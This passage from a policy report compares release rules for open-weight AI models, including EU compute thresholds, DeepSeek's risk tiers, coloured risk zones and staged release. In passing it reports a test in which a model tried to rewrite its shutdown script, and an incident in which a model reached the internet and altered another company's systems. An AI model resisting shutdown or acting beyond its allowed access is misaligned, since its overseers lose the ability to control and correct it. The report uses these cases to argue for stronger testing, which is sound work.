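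| Accept some deaths to reduce a larger risk | Lower risk from later AI is worth, say, another $20 billion a year, which raises the line to 25% | Publishing is probably better than withholding |

The first two positions accept the same facts and value harm and benefit the same way, yet they reach opposite conclusions. They differ only over who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Better evidence could end the disagreement. Both would favour release if experts narrowed the range to between 1% and 3%, and both would oppose it if experts narrowed the range to between 10% and 20%.

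The third position would favour release in all of these cases, because its threshold is 25%. More research on biological weapons wouldn't resolve that disagreement. It is partly about facts, such as how much outside research reduces the danger from later systems, but also about values. Some people would refuse to let a developer knowingly increase the number of people killed by terrorists, even if the release probably saved more lives overall.

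The arithmetic oversimplifies the positions. AI Frontiers would first ask whether screening DNA orders could deal with the risk with less burden, and Özcan and colleagues never say that a large enough benefit would justify a serious danger.

All three positions allow for testing before release. Greenblatt calls it unacceptable for companies not to test effectively for this risk. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and writes that testing should determine whether open models pose an increased risk. If the results are unclear, though, somebody still has to decide which side gets the benefit of the doubt.

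"Burden of proof" can mean the duty to produce evidence or the duty to persuade the decision-maker. The developer is the obvious party to produce the evidence because it has the model and the training records, and it can test before anyone else has a copy. A law could split the two duties by requiring every developer of a capable model to run a worst-case test while requiring the regulator to show that the risk was too high.

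For the most dangerous abilities, there is a good argument for giving the developer both duties, since a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken refusal, can't be reversed. Delaying the imaginary model by six months would cost $2.5 billion in lost benefits, whereas publishing it could cause $100 billion of harm every year if it proved dangerous. But a delay is useful only if somebody uses it to learn something or strengthen defences. Without a deadline and a plan for further tests, a temporary hold could easily become permanent.

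### Who gains and who is harmed

The total benefits of a release can exceed its total harms even when the people harmed get none of the benefits. Businesses save money on AI and researchers get a model whose internals they can study, but this doesn't help the victims of intimate imagery, who are often women and children who never used the model. Casper reports that offenders prefer open models for making child sexual abuse images because they can run them offline, where others have few opportunities to intervene.

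Withholding models also affects some communities more than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that communities in low-resource regions could miss out on AI's benefits without open weights. Some of these regions also have few resources for detecting abuse, so those who may gain the most from a useful release may also be the least protected from a dangerous one. A company deciding for them will probably give most weight to its own customers' interests.

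A rule can handle some of this by requiring precautions against certain harms whatever the model's total benefits. Kamachee and colleagues' proposal for video models, for example, would require effective filtering of sexual content however profitable the model was. Such a rule is easiest to defend when the precaution barely affects other users. It is less helpful for biological weapons, where almost everyone is a possible victim and the precaution might be to withhold the model altogether.

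Liability could make those who publish or host a model pay for some of the harm it causes. An article in War on the Rocks calls the present situation, in which nobody is responsible for such harms, "untenable", but warns that every added requirement may push developers towards less regulated alternatives. Money also can't compensate the victims of a pandemic. Greenblatt suggests that an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, would have a better claim than a company to make decisions of that size.

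### If another country publishes anyway

Many opponents of restrictions argue that restraint by one country or company only sends users to other models. Hedlin (2026) applies this argument to the United States in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, they are often cheaper than closed ones, and many organisations want models they can run and modify themselves. Hedlin argues that if American developers withdrew, riskier Chinese models would spread. He wants the US government to commit tens of billions of dollars to American open models that meet performance and safety standards.

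The argument assumes that China will keep publishing open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing weights and hasn't decided how to balance openness with control. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could change its policy. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Beijing may introduce different rules for different levels of risk. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, also see no guarantee that state support will last. If the United States limits open releases, China might therefore limit them too, but this isn't certain.

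The argument also assumes that users will switch. Dunivin found that among papers relying on one model family, the share using Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, while Qwen's share reached 22.0%. But much of the Chinese models' popularity came from researchers in China. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of papers with Chinese institutional affiliations used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers without such a link used other open-weight models twice as often, at 18.5%. The study covers only scientists, and it can't show what would happen if American developers stopped publishing model weights.

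Ordinary users and attackers also need to be considered separately. A safer American model could attract businesses and researchers, but attackers would still choose whichever model was most useful to them. Similarly, Amodei rejects a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models because legitimate businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse them.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) disputes the idea that a ban on dangerous models would affect only the law-abiding. Most people get models through large platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and the US government can regulate both. MacCarthy compares the objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and notes that gun laws have improved public safety in many countries. The comparison is imperfect because people can copy weights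 almost for free, so a legal ban would probably, like Civitai's ban, deter casual misuse more than misuse by a determined group.

Withholding a model can gain time even when a rival is certain to publish. Suppose a company withholds a model and a foreign competitor publishes an equal one five months later. At Greenblatt's rate of 100,000 deaths a year, the delay would prevent about 42,000 deaths on average, and defenders would have five months to prepare. If the competitor publishes the next day, the delay prevents almost nothing.

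In that last case, though, the public also loses almost nothing when the company holds back, because people can use the competitor's model for research and private work. Someone who argues that competition makes restraint futile therefore can't also argue that restraint would deprive the world of a valuable model. The remaining benefit goes to the company or country whose model people adopt, and a safety threshold was never meant to protect that commercial and political interest.

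International coordination would weaken the argument more than restraint by one country could. Amodei writes that safety testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it is also at risk. MacCarthy would require every model to pass the same safety review before entering the American market, whether it is open or closed, foreign or domestic. That would give a Chinese company that wants American customers a reason to submit its models, but it would have little influence over a developer that gives its weights away and doesn't need those customers.

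## The release rules now in use or proposed

By December 2026, developers and governments had several kinds of rule for open releases. The European rule is based on the number of operations used in training. DeepSeek compares a new model with its rivals. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into coloured zones, and Thinking Machines widens access in steps. The US government reviews some models before release, but apparently not open ones.

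### Training compute in European law

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the company policies. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities, number of users and kinds of output.

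For a language model, a common approximation of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 60 billion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens comes to about 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the line. If its developer stopped at 27 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.7 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply, although the model would probably be about as capable.

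The EU AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models that fall below its systemic-risk threshold. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and explain the model to companies that build on it. The Act waives both duties for a model under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

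Above the threshold, the waiver no longer applies, and the developer has to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can still publish the weights. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall wouldn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

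A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model.

The Act is weakest on modified copies. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 60-billion-parameter model, that threshold is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning at the typical 1% of training compute would take about 1.1 × 10²³, so a group that removed the model's refusals and republished it would stay far below the limit.

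### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. The fullest account is by Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (Guancha [观察者网], 2026), which relied on copies saved by others, reports that the document had disappeared from the company's website a day later. It is unclear why it disappeared, so DeepSeek may yet change the policy.

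It covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard assessment |
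| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Undergo a red-line analysis, add safeguards, pass through a test without service filters, consider a staged release, and get approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Show, in a red-line analysis, a documented margin of safety, and get the committee's approval |

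A model gets a separate tier for each area because one that trails on average scores may still be a leader in a single dangerous subject, as ChinaTechNews explains in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The five red lines, which count chemical and biological weapons separately, come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Approval for DeepSeek's hosted service doesn't carry over to the weights. In a test that Concordia AI published in November, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12% of the time with the service's filters on and 40% of the time with them off. DeepSeek therefore tests the model in all four areas without those filters before publishing any weights.

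This is still a weaker test than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Turning off the filters shows what the weights do as shipped, but not C*, the most an outsider could extract by fine-tuning them. Liu (刘, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the policy also distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is inclined to. That distinction is useful for a hosted service but less so for published weights, because fine-tuning can change what a model is inclined to do.

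DeepSeek decides how closely to examine a model by comparing it with models rivals have published, so its tiers move as rivals publish better ones. Its red lines are meant to mark outcomes that are unacceptable whatever else is available. Having both is sensible because the red lines can stop a release that looks like a small step. DeepSeek also records each model's marginal and cumulative contribution to risk, which should help it notice small increases that compound.

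But L1 models skip the red-line analysis. If another company has already published a model above a red line, DeepSeek could publish any weaker model under its standard procedure. DeepSeek would argue that the release adds nothing to what attackers already have, but that may be wrong if the new model is much cheaper to run.

The middle tier may also be too narrow for the available tests. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the uncertainty range for a single open model's score was wider than the average gap between the best open and closed models. DeepSeek uses different tests for each area, but if they are about as precise as Epoch's index, the company couldn't reliably tell an L2 model from an L1 or L3 model. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.

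The experts work for DeepSeek. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from teams including safety, law, product and operations, and it can invite outsiders. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. Each model's documentation must state which risks the company assessed and why it decided to release the model, but DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish the analysis behind an L3 margin. As with OpenAI's unpublished thresholds, outsiders would learn that a model had passed but not by how much. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

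### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues wrote in their November 2026 framework that thresholds for open-weight models had "not yet been articulated". DeepSeek's policy came out within weeks of that remark. The framework gives no numerical threshold. It sorts models into three zones using red and yellow lines, which it takes from the same source as DeepSeek.

A model belongs in the green zone if its risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it to do harm. Its developer can publish the weights, with documentation and a way for users to report problems. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take precautions. Access stays limited, for example to vetted researchers or to an API while the developer evaluates the weights. A model that crosses a red line goes into the red zone, and its developer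 suspends the release until a new evaluation. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the only remaining measures are those that help society cope with it.

Of the current rules, the green zone is the closest to a limit on C*. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack the weights in many ways, including by fine-tuning, merging and compressing them. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the release method.

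According to the framework, the usual precautions for yellow-zone risks work only on a hosted service. A developer whose only choice is to publish the weights or withhold them would therefore have to withhold them for now if the model poses yellow-zone risks.

How thoroughly a developer should test a model depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs an outside audit and the most intensive evaluation, while one well below them needs only a simplified check. The simplified check saves small developers a lot of work, but it could let through a weak model that is harmful for reasons unrelated to general ability, as GPT-4chan was.

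The framework concerns general-purpose models near the frontier, and its red lines cover the same dangers as DeepSeek's. An earlier version had a longer list. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception by models, self-replication, and collusion between models, but not sexual imagery.

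### Release in stages

Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages rather than setting a threshold. At each stage, the developer chooses the most open form of access that the evidence supports, then uses what it learns to decide on the next stage. A model might go first to a limited group through an API, then to the public through a monitored service, and eventually to anyone who wants the weights. The company says the sequence need not end with open weights.

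Each step has a purpose besides delaying release. Early access lets defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. Vetted researchers can study the weights under controlled conditions. Monitored public access shows what kinds of misuse people attempt, so defenders can prepare before the developer removes the controls.

Hosted fine-tuning falls between API access and downloadable weights. Customers train the model on their own examples, but the developer keeps the weights and can monitor customers, maintain safeguards and close accounts. Customers get much of the benefit of openness, though the service also allows more misuse than an ordinary API. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to favour this approach.

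The published policy is, in the company's words, "not a complete release standard". It leaves four questions open:

- what evidence should justify moving from one step to the next;
- how uncertainty should affect that decision;
- which changes in a model's abilities or ease of use should halt the process;
- how to measure whether society is ready.

Thinking Machines plans to publish evaluations, access criteria and conditions for stopping, which are most of what a release threshold has to specify. Until it does, two people could both follow its policy and still disagree about whether to release a given model.

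The company's decision on Inkling was easier because it found nothing in testing beyond what existing open models could do. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or being easy to customise, would make harmful abilities easier to use. For a model that does go beyond its open rivals, the policy lists factors to consider but not what would count against release.

Z.AI also released GLM-5.3 in stages, starting with its security partners, because of the risk of misuse, it said. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model led other open-weight models in hacking ability. The staged release may still have helped by giving partners time to repair their systems. But it is unclear what finding would have made Z.AI withhold the weights. If none would have, the stages only delayed the release.

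Other companies are trying to change the model instead of the release schedule. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models before publishing the weights. These measures could let them release a model that would otherwise fail a release threshold, provided the ability doesn't return after fine-tuning.

### Review by governments

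American policy has moved away from a general rule for open weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set safety standards and reporting duties for developers of advanced models. It also led to the NTIA's 2024 report, which advised against restricting open weights for the time being. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. That July, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specifically for developing or releasing open-weight models.

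The Trump administration has since started a voluntary safety review of AI models. MacCarthy wrote in August 2026 that little about the review was public, but that it apparently excluded open-weight models, both Chinese and American, including those of Meta and Reflection AI. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which responded to suggestions that the government might restrict Chinese open models.

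The American review apparently stops applying once a developer decides to publish the weights, which is close to the opposite of the stricter standard that Tse and colleagues recommend for open models.

MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. An outside testing company misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in letting that version avoid the scrutiny that 1.1 would face.

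Opponents of including open models say it is pointless to check safeguards that users can remove in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. A stronger answer is that reviewers could measure what a model can do without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. American officials do test some open models, and they examined Kimi K3 with their British counterparts in July. Such testing does not by itself establish a rule for what happens if a model fails.

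The government has much more power over hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an order the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Khawam thinks export controls can still help after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

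China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as mostly about content, intellectual property and users' rights. Britain had no framework specific to open weights in 2025, and the offence in its new Crime and Policing Act isn't a rule for releasing general-purpose models.

### A language model and a video model

Two invented models show how much depends on the choice of rule.

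The language model has 60 billion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens. On a test of hacking ability, it scores 103, compared with 100 for the best open model and 120 for the best closed one. The margin of error is 5 points either way. It is weaker than existing open models in biology, manipulation and loss of control.

The video model makes realistic clips from a description or a photograph, and it runs on a good home computer. Its developer trained it on lightly filtered web video, using 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the European threshold. About 1,050 of the processors that trained Stable Diffusion could do that many operations in a week at full speed.

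The table includes the American review and the proposal by Kamachee and colleagues for video models.

| Rule | Language model | Video model |
|---|---|---|
| European compute threshold | Above the line: test and reduce risks, then publish if the developer chooses | Below the line: publish with lighter duties |
| DeepSeek's tiers | L2 for hacking: publish only after extra analysis and committee approval | Probably L1: publish |
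| Coloured zones | Probably yellow: limit access for now | Outside the intended scope, or green |
| Thinking Machines' stages | Start with defenders and a monitored service | Start with a monitored service |
| American voluntary review | Apparently exempt | Apparently exempt |
| Kamachee and colleagues' proposal | Not covered | Withhold until the developer filters the data and adds safeguards |

For the language model, the European threshold and DeepSeek's tiers both require more work but permit publication. The yellow zone is stricter, because it replaces full publication with limited access. If the developer kept the weights private, the American review would apply to a model that was easier to control.

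These verdicts could also change easily. Training on three trillion fewer tokens would put the language model below the European threshold. Its true score could be anywhere from 98 to 108, so it might belong in L1, and a developer eager to release it could argue that nobody had shown otherwise. The developer could also wait for a rival to publish an open model that scored 110, which would move the language model to L1 without making its weights any less dangerous.

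The video model passes under almost all of the rules because most of them don't cover its main harms. They cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not sexual images of real people made without their consent. DeepSeek's category of harmful manipulation covers persuading or deceiving large groups or people who make important decisions. That could include a fake news clip, but a teenager who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate isn't trying to influence the public. Even for the news clip, DeepSeek would need another video model as its reference.

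Tse and colleagues mention deepfakes as a reason why the loss of reliable labels on AI-made content matters, but they have no red line for intimate imagery. European law gives regulators slightly more scope because it defines systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on fundamental rights. The Commission could therefore try to designate the video model despite its low compute, but the compute threshold would not alert the Commission to it.

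A staged release could reveal the problem if the developer looked for it. People would probably ask a hosted video service for sexual clips of real people within days, and the operator could count those requests as a warning of demand. The developer would still have to test whether the weights could produce the clips without filters and after fine-tuning on adult content, and the policy doesn't specify what result should prevent publication.

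Only the proposal by Kamachee and colleagues would clearly hold back the video model, and it doesn't apply to the language model. A narrow rule can still work well if people don't treat it as a complete one.

### Scores on the five tests

The table applies the five tests of a good threshold to the four main approaches. The scores are rough judgements.

| Test | European compute threshold | DeepSeek's tiers | Coloured zones | Thinking Machines' stages |
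|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable before release | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Predicts harm | Weakly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Covers modified copies | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Stays meaningful as models improve | Only if updated | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Works across modalities | No | No | No | Yes, in principle |

Compute is the easiest measure to apply. If it serves only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, its poor prediction of harm matters less, as long as better tests follow. European law mostly works this way, since crossing the threshold leads to an evaluation rather than a ban. This argument is persuasive for the language model but doesn't help with the video model, which the filter misses.

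DeepSeek's tiers also give a developer something definite to do before release, although the developer has a lot of discretion in choosing the tests and reference models. The zones and stages rate lower because someone has to decide which colour to give a model or whether the evidence supports another step. Tse and colleagues would answer that risk depends on who can use a model and how well society can defend itself, which no single score measures. That is true, but it gives a regulator little to enforce.

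None of the rules predicts harm well. DeepSeek and the zones at least require an estimate of likelihood and severity. A staged release gives some direct evidence of misuse, though probably little of misuse by the most capable attackers.

The zones deal with modified copies best because a green model has to remain acceptable after hostile fine-tuning. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests, but its policy doesn't specify how strong such a test should be. DeepSeek addresses the problem only partly, by testing without the service's filters. This is arguably still an improvement on common practice, since few developers have run worst-case tests at all. Adding fine-tuning to the L2 and L3 requirements would be a small change.

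The European threshold can keep up with progress only if the Commission revises it, which the Act allows. DeepSeek's comparisons adjust automatically, but they become more permissive whenever somebody publishes a stronger model. The red lines limit this loosening for L2 and L3 models. For the zones, Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether cumulative progress calls for a different threshold. The staged policy's main weakness is that it has no fixed line, though this also means it can't become outdated in the same way.

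The poor scores across modalities are reasonable to defend. DeepSeek mainly makes language models, and Tse and colleagues deliberately limit their framework to the most capable general-purpose models to avoid burdening everyone else. Rules for preventing catastrophes needn't also cover intimate imagery, but some rule still needs to cover the video model. Its developer could truthfully report that it was below the European threshold and in DeepSeek's lowest tier, and a reader might take that to mean it was safe to publish.
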